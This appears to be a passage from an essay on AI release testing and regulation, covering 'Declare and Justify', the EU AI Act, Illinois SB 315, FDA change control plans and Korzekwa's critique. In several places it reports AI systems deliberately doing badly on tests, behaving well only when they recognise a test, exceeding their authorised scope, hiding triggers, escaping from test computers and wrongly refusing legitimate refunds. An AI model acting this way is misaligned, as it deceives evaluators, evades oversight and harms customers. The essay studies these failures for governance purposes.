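Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. They are concerned with tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons, rather than with failure rates. A conclusion that an existing model lacks such an ability rests on at least three assumptions:

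- The testers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that can't do the test task can't do the dangerous task either.
- The testers have brought out everything the model can do.

Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. For example, developers who plan to stop when they see an early warning ability must assume that it will appear before the dangerous ability, and that the gap in computing between the two is large enough for a test to fall within it. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the size of that gap, or whether there will be one.

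Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the danger is misuse by people, because testers can have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They are much less hopeful about a model that causes harm on its own, because it may find a way to do so that no human considered, or deliberately do badly on the test. Where developers can't justify the assumptions, they would allow no conclusion beyond the specific tests. The refund certificate follows that rule by limiting its result to "conversations of this kind". Barnett and Thiergart would still have developers run the tests, because the results can be informative.

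This procedure would have helped the refund company. To apply its test result to customers, the company would have had to declare that the test mix resembled live traffic, and a reviewer with access to the order database could have shown that it didn't. The company would also have had to declare either that sessions end by step 50 or that later steps are no riskier. Transcripts from its human staff would probably have cast doubt on the claim about session length, and the company had no evidence for the claim about later steps.

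Declaring assumptions works less well when nobody notices making them. One of the 2026 bugs in Anthropic's programming agent appeared only after a user left a session idle for more than an hour. A tester would be unlikely to list the assumption that no user will do this.

Barnett and Thiergart also want development to halt if an evaluation reveals unacceptable danger or if the developer's justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want reviewers to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They believe developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions, so a strict regulator would have to stop work on any high-risk model whose safety argument depends on those assumptions. People who think a catastrophe is likely may welcome that result. Others will see it as in effect a moratorium, and would prefer a standard of proof that depends on the harm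 at stake. The disclosure requirement is useful on either view, and a regulator could adopt it without the halt.

### What three sets of rules require

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include biometric systems and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The refund agent would probably fall outside this category. The provider of a high-risk system has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider often does this itself, according to the *Article 43* page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses require only an internal check. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider can choose an internal check if it has applied the official standards or specifications in full. Otherwise, it needs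 an outside assessor, called a notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the law already requires for the product.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment. Article 72 also obliges providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate its "continuous compliance". This monitoring is essential because the reassessment rule doesn't cover changes in the customers, or changes to the system that the provider hasn't noticed.

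These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act so that the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the Omnibus, late technical standards and late national assessment arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore release a listed system in November 2027, leave its design alone, and never have to assess it under these rules.

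The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) regulates developers rather than individual products. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Advice that harmed one user at a time would fall outside the definition.

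From the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, it must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its payment can't depend on the findings. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. This is narrower than suggested by the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI models. The developer defines the danger thresholds in its framework, and an auditor could correctly report that it had done everything it promised even if the model had a hidden trigger that none of the promised tests contained.

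Because the audits are periodic, a developer may release several models between them. The Act partly fills this gap by requiring a transparency report with every new or substantially modified model. Large developers' reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

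The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approach to AI in medical devices accounts for changes from the start. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it accepts both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again each time. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

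Suppose a program looks for tumours in scans, and its manufacturer expects to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The manufacturer's plan for this change could specify which scans the retrained version must read and what share of the tumours it must find. If the retrained version passes, hospitals can get the update without another FDA review. The FDA has then given one approval that covers both the device and the procedure for changing it, and the manufacturer supplies new evidence with each planned change.

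The refund company could use this idea by deciding in advance which tests a new version must pass. It could do this for changes it controls, such as adding a language or tool, but not for changes a model provider makes without telling it.

| Rules | What the assessor checks | What brings a new check | Type of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | A substantial modification | One-time, with continuous monitoring by the provider |
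| Illinois SB 315 | Whether a large developer follows the law and its own framework | Each new year | Periodic, with reports on new models and incidents |
| FDA change control plans | A medical device and the procedure for changing it | Each planned change, which the manufacturer tests, and some unplanned ones, which the FDA reviews | One-time approval, with new tests at each planned change |

Neither Article 43 nor the Illinois Act sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials, so a company can comply with either without producing a certificate like the refund agent's.

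### What a release test is good for

A clean test proves little, but requiring one is still useful because a failed test can be enough to stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters report based on the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to act in. OpenAI didn't need a precise failure rate to make that decision.

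Tests can work well as a gate because frequent failures take few runs to find. If a model oversteps its permissions in 1 of every 20 runs, 100 runs have a 99.4% chance of showing it. The same 100 runs have only a 1% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, but stopping the worst systems is still worth the small effort.

The gate works poorly for a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The second refund agent, for example, would probably get through all 10,000 test conversations without a failure. That result would do harm if the company used it to justify skipping a small first stage of release. Supporters of the gate can reply that a pass should mean only that the testers found no reason to stop. That rule is sensible but hard to follow, as OpenAI found when it trusted favourable numbers over its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision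 is evidence that a developer will act on a bad result, but it doesn't show that a developer will know when to distrust a good one.

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) objects to relying on a sequence of building, testing and then releasing AI systems. One of his two main reasons is that nobody can yet evaluate a finished AI system reliably, because its behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

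In a simulation of evolution, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the organism's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the organism if it copied faster than its parent. The speeds stayed level for a time and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These were very simple programs with no understanding of tests, so a system can evade an evaluation without planning to.

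Korzekwa's other reason is that an advanced system can do serious harm before release, for example by escaping from the computers its developers are testing it on. METR later made a similar argument, and the Hugging Face break-in supports it. A certificate issued at release can't prevent such harm.

The evidence for Korzekwa's claim about unreliable tests is more mixed. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, which is much better than no information. But the replays covered fairly common failures in ordinary conversation, so the result offers little reassurance about the systems that mainly concern Korzekwa, which might hide their goals or seek power.

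His argument is weakest for products like the refund agent, which can't do much harm before release and can lose only a limited amount of money afterwards. He confines his claim to advanced AI and accepts that rules modelled on product safety may help alongside others. The FDA's change plans and Europe's monitoring duties also show that product regulation goes beyond the simple sequence he criticises. These additions help when a system or its users change after release. They don't address harm during development, though the Illinois Act at least requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

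Certification may therefore seem to work where a system's use is bounded and its possible harms are tolerable. The refund agent seems to meet both conditions. Its task is narrow, each mistake costs at most $100, most mistakes eventually show up in the accounts, and the company can switch the agent off. If its estimated failure rate were wrong by a factor of three, that would be embarrassing but not disastrous.

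Even for a refund agent, someone has to decide whose harms count. The certificate defines a failure as a refund that the rules forbid, so an agent that refused thousands of legitimate refunds would still meet its terms, at the customers' expense. A general chatbot is much harder to certify because people bring it homework, legal problems and suicidal thoughts, and no company can call the worst possible outcomes tolerable. A low failure rate is also less reassuring when one fault can affect every user on the same day, because small individual harms may add up to a large total.

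The boundary can also fail. Anthropic's hacking tests were supposed to be sealed but turned out to be connected to the internet. A company that relies on bounded use should test the boundary separately from the model, by trying to send money or data past it with ordinary software. For the refund agent, the company should check that the code stops payments at $5,000 a day, and check again whenever the agent gets a new tool.
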